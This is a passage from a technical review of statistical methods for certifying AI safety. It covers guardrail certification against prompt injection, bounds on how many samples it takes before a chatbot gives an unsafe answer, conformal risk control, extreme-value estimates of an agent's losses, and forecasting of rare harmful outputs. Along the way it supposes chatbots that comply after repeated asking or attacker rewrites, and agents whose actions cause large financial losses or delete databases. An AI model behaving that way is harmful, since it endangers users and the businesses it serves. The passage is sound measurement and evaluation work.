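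Another solution is to make the choices on separate data. Jawad and colleagues did this for guardrails, which are filters that block malicious inputs or outputs. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to reply "BLOCK" or "ALLOW". They wanted instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of attacks it missed below a target, with 90% confidence.

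Their first method generates 20 sets of instructions using only training data. It then computes the exact bound for each on held-out data, with δ divided by 20, and picks the most permissive set that passes. Dividing δ makes the test noticeably stricter when data are scarce. On one dataset with 149 attacks for certification and a 10% target, a set could miss at most 5 attacks and still pass, compared with 9 if it had been the only set tested. The method certified no set in 4 of 12 settings for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads.

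The second method rewrites the instructions repeatedly, using earlier certification results, which would normally invalidate the held-out data. To prevent this, it first computes a bound from the training data and uses the held-out data only if that bound is below the target. If the held-out bound is lower than the training bound, the method reports the training bound, so the only information the search gets from the held-out data is that the check succeeded. If the check fails, the method reports a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out. This method certified instructions in all 12 settings.

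Every certified guardrail met its target on the test data. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the second method on 50 random splits of one dataset. It certified instructions in 49 splits at a 20% target and in all 50 at a 30% target, and none exceeded its target. On average, the certified instructions missed 9% of attacks at the 20% target and 15% at the 30% target, about half of what the targets allowed. Guardrails with stricter targets blocked more harmless messages. With one model, the certified guardrail let through 86% of harmless messages at a 30% target but only 58% at a 10% target.

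## Time to the first unsafe answer and conformal methods

A chatbot that refuses a request once may comply if the user keeps asking. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts for each prompt how many answers a user can draw before one is unsafe. The time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, is the position of the first unsafe answer. If the answers are independent and the prompt's elicitation probability is q, T averages 1/q. T is also defined when the answers depend on each other, for example when an attacker rewrites the prompt after every refusal.

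For each new prompt, the method gives a lower bound L on the number of answers needed to reach the first unsafe one, without drawing any answers to that prompt. The target is 90% coverage, so for at least 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe answer should be the L-th or later.

### Censored waiting times

If a prompt produces an unsafe answer once in a million draws, an evaluator who draws 500 answers will almost certainly see none, and will know only that T, the number of draws up to and including the first unsafe answer, is above 500. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They call such observations censored and handle them with a branch of statistics called survival analysis. Recording T as 500 would make the prompt look more dangerous than it is, and leaving out every prompt that stayed safe would do the same to the whole set of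 prompts.

Davidov and colleagues used 99,442 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed them, and an automatic classifier flagged the toxic completions. They drew 500 completions for each of half the prompts and trained a predictor to estimate a prompt's elicitation probability from its text. That estimate determines how many draws give any chosen chance of at least one unsafe answer. For example, a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe answer within about 105 draws.

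With a perfect predictor, L could be the number of draws that carries a 10% risk. Real predictors make mistakes, so the method calibrates the predictor on another fifth of the prompts. For each risk level, it estimates the share of calibration prompts that produced an unsafe answer earlier than predicted. It then uses the highest risk level for which this share is at most 10% at that level and every lower one. If the predictor is too optimistic, L might be the number of draws that it predicts will carry a 4% risk.

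### Allocating the sampling budget

Checking whether a prompt stays safe for 1,000 answers can require generating all 1,000. To save money, Davidov and colleagues test only some of the calibration prompts and give the tested ones more weight. A prompt that had a 50% chance of being tested counts double, because it also represents a similar prompt they skipped.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If the evaluator gave every prompt a random limit averaging 100 answers, regardless of the prompt's content, the limit would reach 500 answers only 0.7% of the time under the geometric distribution that Davidov and colleagues use for this comparison. A prompt whose limit reached 500 would have a weight of about 150.

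Their preferred method generates either all the answers needed to check a prompt's prediction or none, since stopping partway would not show whether the prediction was right. It chooses the testing probabilities that minimize the average weight within the budget, which makes each probability proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers the prompt needs, up to a maximum of 1.

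For example, suppose half of the prompts need 100 answers, the other half need 400, and the budget averages 150 per prompt. The best plan tests every 100-answer prompt and half of the 400-answer prompts, for an average weight of 1.5. If the evaluator instead set aside 150 answers for each prompt, they could test only 37.5% of the 400-answer prompts, and the average weight would be 1.83. The evaluator has to fix the probability of testing each prompt before seeing any answers, because adjusting the budget in response to the answers would bias the estimate.

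In the experiment, Davidov and colleagues also capped every prediction at twice the average budget per prompt, which kept all weights at 2 or below. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget from 10 to 1,200 answers per prompt and varied little over five runs. The bounds rose with the budget and eventually exceeded those of the uncalibrated predictor, which was too cautious on this dataset. On artificial data, the uncalibrated predictor was not cautious enough, and its coverage fell below 90%.

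The cap limited L to at most 20 answers at the smallest budget and 2,400 at the largest. If answers are independent, a prompt with an elicitation probability of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ reaches a 10% risk within 2,400 draws. A prompt with a probability of one in a million would take about 105,000 draws to reach the same risk, so its bound would be true but very loose.

The theorem behind the method also guarantees less than the 90% target. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and weights of up to 2, it guarantees at least 85.6% coverage with 95% confidence, if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. This coverage is an average over prompts, and Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for their high bounds, which an operator would be most tempted to leave unmonitored.

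### A guarantee from ranks

With an unlimited budget, the evaluator could keep sampling answers to each calibration prompt until one was unsafe. No observation would be censored, so ordinary conformal prediction would work. This method, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, uses a predictor's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. The range contains the truth with a chosen probability, however bad the predictor is.

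The proof applies the counting argument behind the repaired Chebyshev bound to ranks. If n past scores and one new score are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. It therefore exceeds all the earlier scores with probability 1/(n + 1), and ties can only lower this probability.

By the same reasoning, the new score is at or below the k-th smallest of the earlier ones with probability at least k/(n + 1). To reach 95%, the evaluator multiplies n + 1 by 0.95 and rounds up, which for 200 scores gives the 191st smallest. In *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2022) did this for a model of Californian house prices, using its errors on 150 city blocks. They found that the error on one more block would be below roughly $80,000 with 90% probability. A more accurate model would have lowered the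 dollar figure without changing the 90% probability.

### A billion future uses

Now suppose there are N future cases instead of one. The largest of all n + N scores is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability that it is among the future cases is

N / (n + N).

This is also the probability that at least one future score exceeds every past one. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the full distribution of the number of future cases that stay below a threshold, and this formula is a special case. Adding up N separate chances of 1/(n + 1) would give a much worse answer, which exceeds 100% once N is above n + 1. The separate chances overlap, because when the maximum in the test is low, many future cases are likely to exceed it.

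When each test records only a pass or a failure, the probability that all n tests pass and at least one of the next N uses fails is at most N/(n + N). The probability equals this limit when the n + N cases come from a shuffled log that contains exactly one failure.

The table applies the formula to a service with a billion future uses. The last column shows the probability of at least one failure if the failure rate equals its exact 95% upper bound after a test with no failures.

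| Clean tests | N/(n + N) for a billion uses | 95% upper bound on the chance of a failure in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 95% |
| 19 billion | 5% | 15% |
| 99 billion | 1% | 3% |

Nineteen billion tests would be about eight days of ChatGPT traffic at its mid-2025 level. The 5% is a marginal guarantee, which means it bounds the probability that a system passes every test and then fails in use, not the probability that it fails given that it has passed. A system that fails on average once in a billion uses has a 37% chance of passing a billion tests. If it passes, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next billion uses. The probability of both is 23%, which is within the table's 50% bound.

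### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the argument from ranks to average losses. They assume that a system has a setting that makes it more cautious, such as a threshold for withholding answers, and that more caution never increases the loss on any case. Let R be the average loss on n test cases at a given setting, and let B be the largest possible loss. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

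n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof compares the chosen setting with the one the evaluator would choose if they already knew the next case's loss at every setting and included it in the average. That loss is at most B, so the left side of the condition is at least as large as the average over all n + 1 cases. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. At the hypothetical setting, the n + 1 losses average at most α, and the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is at most α. More caution never raises the loss, so the same bound holds at the chosen setting.

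The term B/(n + 1) covers the possibility that the next case causes the maximum loss, B. If a single use could cause $1 million of damage, showing that the average damage is at most $1 takes 999,999 test cases, even if all are harmless. If nobody can name a maximum loss, the method gives no guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the requirement that caution never increases the loss, the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target. The error rate among the answers a system gives can break this requirement, because a stricter threshold sometimes withholds mostly correct answers. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring wrong answers as a share of all inputs and counting withheld answers as harmless. That share never rises as the system withholds more, but a system can score well on it by answering very little.

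Two recent papers relax the requirement that the loss be monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces it with stability, which roughly means that adding one case should hardly change the choice of setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows any bounded loss but adds an excess to α. The more settings the evaluator chooses among, the more data they need to keep that excess small.

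Kotte's procedure for structured output has the same name as the original method, but it guarantees its target with 90% confidence rather than only on average.

### Why the marginal guarantee looks three times tighter

After 520 prompts with no failures, R is zero and B is 1, so conformal risk control can support an α of 1/521, or 0.19%. That is a third of the exact 95% bound, which is 0.57%. The ratio is about the same for any large test with no failures, because conformal risk control gives roughly 1/n and the exact bound is roughly 3/n.

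Suppose an evaluator sets a threshold at the largest of n independent test scores. The share of future cases above the threshold varies from test to test because the largest score does. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof that the share below the k-th smallest score follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. When k equals n, the share above the threshold averages 1/(n + 1) and exceeds p with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the exact bound after a clean result, so the average and the bound come from the same distribution.

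The distribution has a mean of 0.19% and a 95th percentile of 0.57%. The share exceeds the mean in 37% of tests, so reporting the mean, 1/(n + 1), as an upper confidence bound would give only 63% confidence.

An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how much results can vary around the average. They used 1,000 medical images to set how generously a model should mark polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the 10% target, though some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images.

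To get a guarantee with stated confidence, the evaluator sets the threshold at a higher-ranked score. With 200 test scores, the 191st smallest is enough for a marginal guarantee, which is a 95% chance, averaged over tests, that the next case will fall below the threshold. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of all future cases will fall below it, the evaluator needs the 196th, according to the formula from Hult and colleagues. The marginal guarantee needs at least 19 scores to give any threshold, and the stated-confidence guarantee needs at least 59.

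Covering more than the target is wasteful in some applications, so Marques calculates how many test cases are needed to keep the true coverage within a small range around the target. It takes 1,806 test cases to be 95% sure that a threshold set for 95% coverage will cover between 94% and 96% of future cases.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is not enough for the stronger guarantee and that the cases should be independent. For example, if someone shuffles 20 known scores and reveals 19, the last one is determined. The probability that it is the highest of the 20 is 1/20 before the reveal, but either 0 or 1 afterwards. No rule based on exchangeability alone could keep that probability low for every set of 19 revealed scores.

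### A quantile mistaken for an average

*Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, an AAAI 2026 workshop paper by Zhang and Kang, compares several bounds on how often AI agents fail. They ran Claude Code on 1,200 programming problems and scored each result 1 if it was unsafe, which included code that failed to compile, and 0 otherwise. They report that 14.2% of the results were unsafe and that a conformal certificate gave the lowest valid upper bound, 15.4%.

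Their conformal certificate is the 95% quantile of 200 calibration scores, which is the smallest value with at least 95% of the scores at or below it. Their formula for the guarantee gives a 95% probability that the next score will be at or below this quantile. That guarantee applies to one future case, but in their tables they use the quantile as an upper bound on the average failure rate.

When every score is 0 or 1, the quantile can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 if at most 10 of the 200 results are unsafe, and 1 otherwise. At a failure rate of 14.2%, about 28 would be unsafe, so the certificate would almost always be 1 and could never be 15.4%. If the published number is an average over the 20 trials, it would be a multiple of 5%, and an average near 15% would mean that most certificates were 0, far below the true rate.

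The other bounds also differ from the values their formulas give. The recalculation below uses all 1,200 problems; using fewer would raise the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds.

| Method | Bound reported | Bound from the stated formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 17.1% | 18.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Conformal quantile | 15.4% | 100% |
| Exact binomial | not reported | about 16% |

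No single sample size explains the differences. The reported Hoeffding bound would require about 2,200 problems and the empirical Bernstein bound about 6,000. With the stated formulas and 1,200 problems, empirical Bernstein has no advantage over Hoeffding.

The coverage figures have a similar problem. Zhang and Kang define coverage as the share of 20 trials in which the bound was at or above the true rate, so it has to be a multiple of 5%, but they report 95.4% for Hoeffding and 94.9% for empirical Bernstein. Their Hoeffding bound is also 2.9 percentage points above the sample rate, and a bound that far above it should hold in more than 99% of tests of this size.

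They also conclude that the newer methods cut certified risk by an average of 47%, but that figure is the reduction in the gap between the bound and the observed failure rate. The bounds themselves fell by about a tenth, from an average of 14.4% to between 12.8% and 13.2%.

A conformal method for averages would not have produced a 95% bound here either. With 170 failures in 1,200 problems, the left side of the condition for conformal risk control is 171/1,201, or 14.2%. Over repeated tests, this figure averages slightly more than the true failure rate, but in any one test it has a nearly even chance of being below that rate.

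At a failure rate of 14.2%, calculating the quantile correctly would at least have been harmless, because it would have given a bound of 100%, which is always true. The danger is greater for systems that fail less often. A system with a failure rate of 4% would have 10 or fewer failures among 200 results about 82% of the time, and each time the quantile would give a certified failure rate of zero.

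## Large losses, heavy tails and extreme-value theory

Conformal risk control, Hoeffding's inequality and its refinements all need a known maximum loss to bound an average. Losses caused by an AI agent with access to a company's payment system may have no obvious maximum, and most of the average harm could come from a few enormous losses that never appear in a test. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers use for floods and large claims, uses the largest observed losses to estimate how often still larger ones occur. *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains* (Michelucci and Venturini, 2025) applies it to the errors of prediction models. The estimates can be useful, but they are not distribution-free because the method assumes that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape.

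### Why average harm is harder to bound than a failure rate

Suppose an agent's losses average $1 per use. Now change the agent so that, with probability 10⁻⁵, a use costs M dollars instead. The new loss has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 uses, since (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 is 0.905. The change adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, however the evaluator defines a failure. But it adds about M/100,000 dollars to the average loss, which is $10 if M is 1 million and $10,000 if M is 1 billion. This increase has no limit as M grows.

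Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that this makes a useful distribution-free bound on an average impossible. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which starts by assuming that some rule gives a valid 95% upper bound on average harm for every possible system. For any amount, such as $1 million, we can choose M so that the changed agent's average harm equals that amount. The bound must then be at least $1 million in at least 95% of tests of the changed agent. But about 90% of those tests contain no loss of M and look like tests of the original agent. The bound must therefore be at least $1 million in at least 85% of tests of the original agent, whose true average harm is $1.

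Making the extra loss rarer and larger brings that 85% arbitrarily close to 95%, and the same argument works for $1 billion or any other amount. A valid rule must therefore give an infinite bound at least 95% of the time, even for a harmless agent.

Lower bounds on the average loss are possible because losses cannot fall below zero. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that several tests are valid without a known maximum loss. If one of 1,000 sampled uses cost $1 million and the rest cost nothing, one of these tests shows with 95% confidence that the average loss is at least $19 per use. Such a bound can show that a system is too dangerous to deploy, but not that it is safe. Zhu and Duchi mention that their tests could certify that average spending stays within a budget, but that would require an upper bound, which needs a further assumption such as a known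 maximum.

An evaluator can't get around the theorem by estimating the missing information from the same data. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists the variance and the largest possible value among other quantities that have no useful upper bound for the same reason, so any limit on them has to come from outside the test.

### Assuming a maximum or a variance

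A known maximum loss is the simplest addition. If 10,000 uses cause no loss and no use can cost more than $1 million, the 95% upper bound on average harm is about $300 per use. The bound is proportional to the maximum, so it rises to $300,000 if a use could cost $1 billion. Every loss has some maximum, since nothing can cost more than the whole world is worth, but a maximum that large gives a bound too high to be useful. A maximum of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, would give a bound of $30 billion per use.

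An evaluator who knows a limit on the variance of the losses doesn't need a known maximum. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey one suitable method, median-of-means. The evaluator splits the losses into equal groups and averages each group, so a single huge loss can distort only one average. The estimate is the median of those averages.

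For example, suppose 9,600 losses are split into 24 groups of 400, and a single loss has standard deviation σ. Each group's average has a standard deviation of σ/20, so by Chebyshev's inequality it is within σ/10 of the true average at least 75% of the time. The median of the 24 group averages can be off by more than σ/10 only if at least 12 of them are, which has a probability below 5%. The median plus σ/10 is therefore a 95% upper bound on the true average.

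At 95% confidence, this is worse than applying Chebyshev's inequality to the plain average, which gives a margin of σ/22. Median-of-means has the smaller margin only above about 99.4% confidence. If the evaluator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error, its margin with n losses is about 21σ/√n, compared with 1,000σ/√n for the plain average. Lugosi and Mendelson also prove that no method can do much better in general. Their proof compares two systems that differ only in a rare, large value. The chance that this value never appears in the test data, leaving the two systems' data identical, is at least twice the accepted chance of error. Any estimate based on such data must be far off for at least one of the systems.

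The margin is only as reliable as the value of σ. Replacing σ with the sample standard deviation would give a plug-in bound, which can be far too low if the test misses a rare disaster. The evaluator needs an actual number for σ. Knowing only that the variance is finite isn't enough, because it is finite for every value of M in Bahadur and Savage's argument.

Median-of-means can still work when the variance is infinite, given a limit on the average of a lower power of the deviations, such as |X − μ|^1.5, where μ is the true average. With this limit, the margin shrinks as n^(−1/3), and no other method achieves a faster rate. Halving the margin then takes eight times as many trials, compared with four when the variance is finite.

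### The shape of a tail

Extreme-value theory makes an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose an operator records the largest loss of each day. As the number of uses per day grows, the distribution of this maximum, after shifting and rescaling, may approach a fixed form. If it does, that form must be one of three types.

The Weibull type describes losses with a finite maximum that large losses approach gradually. The Gumbel type covers most distributions whose tails fall off about as fast as an exponential curve or faster, including the bell curve. The Fréchet type describes heavy tails, in which the probability of exceeding a loss falls only as a power of its size. One formula, the generalized extreme-value distribution, covers all three:

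P(maximum ≤ z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − m)/s]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here m sets the location of the distribution and s sets its scale. The shape parameter ξ is negative for the Weibull type, zero for the Gumbel type (where the formula is read as its limit as ξ → 0) and positive for the Fréchet type.

Recording only daily maxima wastes data, because the second-largest loss on a bad day may be larger than the maximum on a quiet one. The peaks-over-threshold method instead uses every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same condition on the tail, the excesses over u approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

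P(X > u + x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ).

The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the formula for maxima, though the scale differs. If ξ is negative, the probability reaches zero at a loss of u + s/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/s).

When ξ is positive, it also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. At ξ = 1/2, doubling a very large loss makes it about a quarter as likely but quadruples its square. Losses between $2 million and $4 million then contribute as much to the variance as losses between $1 million and $2 million, and each further doubling of the range adds the same amount again, so the variance is infinite. At ξ = 1, doubling a loss makes it half as likely, and the mean is infinite as well.

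### One extrapolation

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test uses cost more than $1,000, and the excesses have a scale of $1,000. The estimated probability that a use costs more than $1,000 + x is

0.01 × (1 + ξx/1,000)^(−1/ξ).

To find the loss that one use in a million exceeds, the evaluator sets this equal to 10⁻⁶ and solves for x. With ξ = 0.5, x is 1,000 × (10,000^0.5 − 1)/0.5, or $198,000, so the loss is $199,000. Other values of ξ give very different answers:

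| Shape parameter ξ | Loss exceeded once in a million uses | Probability of a loss above $100,000 | Average harm per use from losses above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $5,200 | 0 | $18 |
| 0 | $10,200 | 10⁻⁴⁵ | $20 |
| 0.25 | $37,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | $23 |
| 0.5 | $199,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | $30 |
| 0.75 | $1.3 million | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | $50 |
| 1 | $10 million | 10⁻⁴ | infinite |

A hundred excesses give only a rough estimate of ξ. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√100, so an estimate of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. The loss exceeded once in a million uses could then be anywhere from about $30,000 to well over $1 million.

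That range still assumes that the formula is right. The formula is an approximation for high thresholds, and the data cannot show whether $1,000 is high enough. If the agent's ordinary losses come from small billing mistakes, but one use in 100,000 deletes a customer database, the billing mistakes could fit a generalized Pareto curve perfectly and provide no information about deleted databases. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines an extreme quantile as one above the highest data point, where an evaluator can rely only on the fitted curve.

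The same assumption can also give finite answers in other methods. Ordinary conformal intervals become infinitely wide when the required confidence is too high for the amount of calibration data. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) note this problem in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* and address it by combining conformal methods with extreme-value theory. Guarantees that don't model the tail usually still require the loss to have a maximum. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) describes one such result for testing models on rare kinds of input, and leaves its extension to unbounded losses as an open question.

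### The largest errors of prediction models

Michelucci and Venturini aim to estimate the largest error a model might make when predicting a number. They randomly split a dataset into training and validation parts, train the model, record its largest validation error, and repeat this many times. They then fit the generalized extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and also fit the generalized Pareto distribution to all errors above a threshold.

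They used three datasets. The first was synthetic, with x between −5 and 5 and y equal to x² plus random noise between −5 and 5. The second contained records of 442 diabetes patients, with a score for the progression of each patient's disease. The third contained 1,853 records of life expectancy in different countries and years. The table shows the results for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent with several inputs. The last two columns come from putting the published parameters into the formula for maxima.

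| Dataset | Average error | Fitted ξ | Reported 95% limit on the largest error | Limit from the fitted parameters | Maximum implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6.97 | −0.42 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Diabetes | 44.9 | −0.32 | 177.2 | 172.8 | 185.5 |
| Life expectancy | 2.8 years | −0.30 | 25.6 years | 21.3 years | 23.5 years |

Two of the reported limits can't be right, because they are higher than the maximum that the fit allows. For life expectancy, reversing the sign of ξ gives exactly the reported 25.6 years, an easy mistake to make because software packages use different sign conventions. For the synthetic data, the reported limit on the squared error is 465.7, which is the square of 21.6, not 27.4. These mistakes err on the side of caution by making the limits too high, but reversing the sign of a positive ξ would replace a heavy tail with a bounded one and make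 the limit far too low.

Michelucci and Venturini say the diabetes model's error will stay below their limit "in 95% of cases", but the limit applies to the largest error in a validation set of about 88 patients. If the errors were independent, an individual patient's error would exceed it only about once in 1,700 predictions. They also report that 79% of errors on the synthetic data are below 19, but this is the share among errors that exceed 15. If x is spread evenly, only about 5% of errors exceed 15, so roughly 1% of all errors exceed 19.

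They compared the fitted quantiles with the observed ones and found close agreement on the synthetic data. This shows that the curve describes the errors used to fit it, but it doesn't test the curve on larger errors. They also resampled the maxima to get confidence intervals. For the diabetes data, the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.330 to −0.320, which is far too narrow for 442 patients. The maxima come from repeated splits of the same patients, so they are not independent, and more splits would narrow the interval further without adding any patients. If the same ten patients always had the largest errors, at least one of them would be in the validation set in about 89% of splits, and the maximum in each of those splits would come from one of the ten.

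The threshold fit for the same patients gives a ξ of −0.18 instead of −0.32, although in theory the two values should agree. It implies a maximum error of 195 instead of 185.5, a difference that is small in practice but much larger than the confidence interval suggests.

A comparison of seven types of model on the synthetic data shows how much the shape parameter, ξ, can matter. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, has a 95% limit of about 8.0 on its largest error, compared with 8.5 for a support vector regressor. But its ξ is closer to zero (−0.065 compared with −0.294), so its implied maximum error is higher, at 13.5 compared with 9.3. The 95% interval for gradient boosting's ξ runs from −0.102 to −0.001. Across that interval, with the other parameters fixed, the implied maximum ranges from 11 to 439, while the data values lie between −5 and 30.

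Every fitted ξ in the study is negative, so the study never tests the method on a heavy tail. The negative values are unsurprising for the synthetic data, since both x and the noise have fixed limits. Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge that the method needs errors whose distribution stays constant, a well-chosen threshold and enough data. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, estimate ξ in a way that always gives a negative value. This makes sense when the errors are known to have a maximum, but for an agent's financial losses it would rule out by assumption the heavy tail that the evaluator is worried about.

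### Bounding each severity level separately

An evaluator who doesn't trust any assumption about the tail can bound how often losses exceed each of several levels, instead of bounding the average loss. The loss from each use either exceeds a given level or doesn't, so the exact binomial bound applies whatever the distribution of losses. The evaluator should choose the levels before seeing the data. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold together, they can divide the 5% error probability among the levels.

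Suppose a test of 10,000 independent uses gives the counts below. With four levels, each bound has 98.75% confidence.

| Loss above | Uses observed | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 1.25% |
| $10,000 | 5 | 0.13% |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0.044% |
| $1 million | 0 | 0.044% |

The bound stops falling once the level exceeds the largest observed loss, because the test has no data that would distinguish a $100,000 loss from a $1 million one. With ξ = 0.5, the generalized Pareto estimate of the probability of a loss above $100,000 was 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 110 times lower than the bound. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

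These bounds also limit part of the average harm. The portion of each loss between $1,000 and $10,000 adds at most $9,000 × 1.25% to the average. Adding the same calculation for the next two intervals shows that the portion between $1,000 and $1 million adds at most about $620 per use. The portion above $1 million could add another $438,000 if a use could cost up to $1 billion, and any amount if losses have no maximum.

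A regulator could avoid that last step by setting a separate limit for each level of loss, such as one use in 100 for losses above $1,000 and one in a million for losses above $1 million. Verifying the stricter limit at 95% confidence would still take about 3 million uses without a loss above $1 million, or 4.4 million if the evaluator splits the 5% error allowance equally among four levels.

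## Forecasting rare language-model behaviour from small tests

A test of 1,000 queries can show how close a model came to failing, even though it cannot show that the model fails less than once in a million uses. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts is riskier than one that never does, but a test with one answer per query would probably record both as safe. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast failures across far more queries than they tested. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer contains the harmful behavior, and extrapolate from the ten highest.

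The method needs much less data than an exact bound, but its forecasts have no confidence level. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts can be far too low. They tried to fix this by training models whose worst behaviour is easier to forecast.

### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It has five steps:

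1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of M test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier queries get higher scores.
3. Give each of the ten highest scores a rarity. The i-th highest score stands for a level that i in every M + 1 queries reach.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the rarity on the other.
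5. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The score can be any real number, so every point on the line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. A query with an elicitation probability of exactly zero has no finite score, so the method needs at least ten queries with some measurable risk. The method could not forecast failures in a system where one query in a million always fails and the rest never do.

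For example, suppose an evaluator tests 999 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.001%, and the scores of the ten riskiest lie exactly on a line. The last three rows of the table are forecasts.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tenth riskiest) | 0.001% | 11.5 | −2.44 |
| 200 (fifth riskiest) | 0.005% | 9.87 | −2.29 |
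| 1,000 (riskiest) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 4.14 | −1.42 |
| 100,000 | 8.3% | 2.49 | −0.91 |
| 1 million | 22% | 1.49 | −0.40 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.51 to the score, which multiplies −log p by 0.6.

Jones and colleagues use the line to make three forecasts. One is the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries. In this example, it is 8.3% for 100,000 queries. Another is the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a given threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line gives about one query in 32 million.

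The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer is harmful when the model answers each deployment query once. If the line holds for all rarer queries and the safest 99% of queries add almost nothing, 100,000 queries would produce 0.87 harmful answers on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer would be 58%, compared with a forecast of 8.3% for the single worst query. About 87% of the expected harmful answers come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, where the estimate depends entirely on extrapolating the line.

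A single test query can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest query had an elicitation probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would rise from 8.3% to 43%. If the line in the table were exactly right, about 15% of ten-query tests would contain a query that risky.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line, but only if their tail is of the Gumbel type, with a shape parameter ξ of zero. The method assumes this value instead of estimating it, which removes a large source of uncertainty from the calculation, but the forecast will be wrong if ξ is not zero.

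Jones and colleagues support the assumption by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimization, since a larger n means a longer search for a query that triggers the behaviour. They offer the analogy as intuition, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well its forecasts have matched real outcomes.

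### How close the forecasts came

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and they discarded any query that contained the key term of the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and another 10,000 to 90,000 as the deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024, answered the queries.

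In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability is the probability that the model answers with one particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues could compute this from the model's word probabilities, without sampling any answers. It excludes every other wording of the same information, so it is lower than the probability of a harmful answer.

They compared the method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error size in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

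| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 240) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
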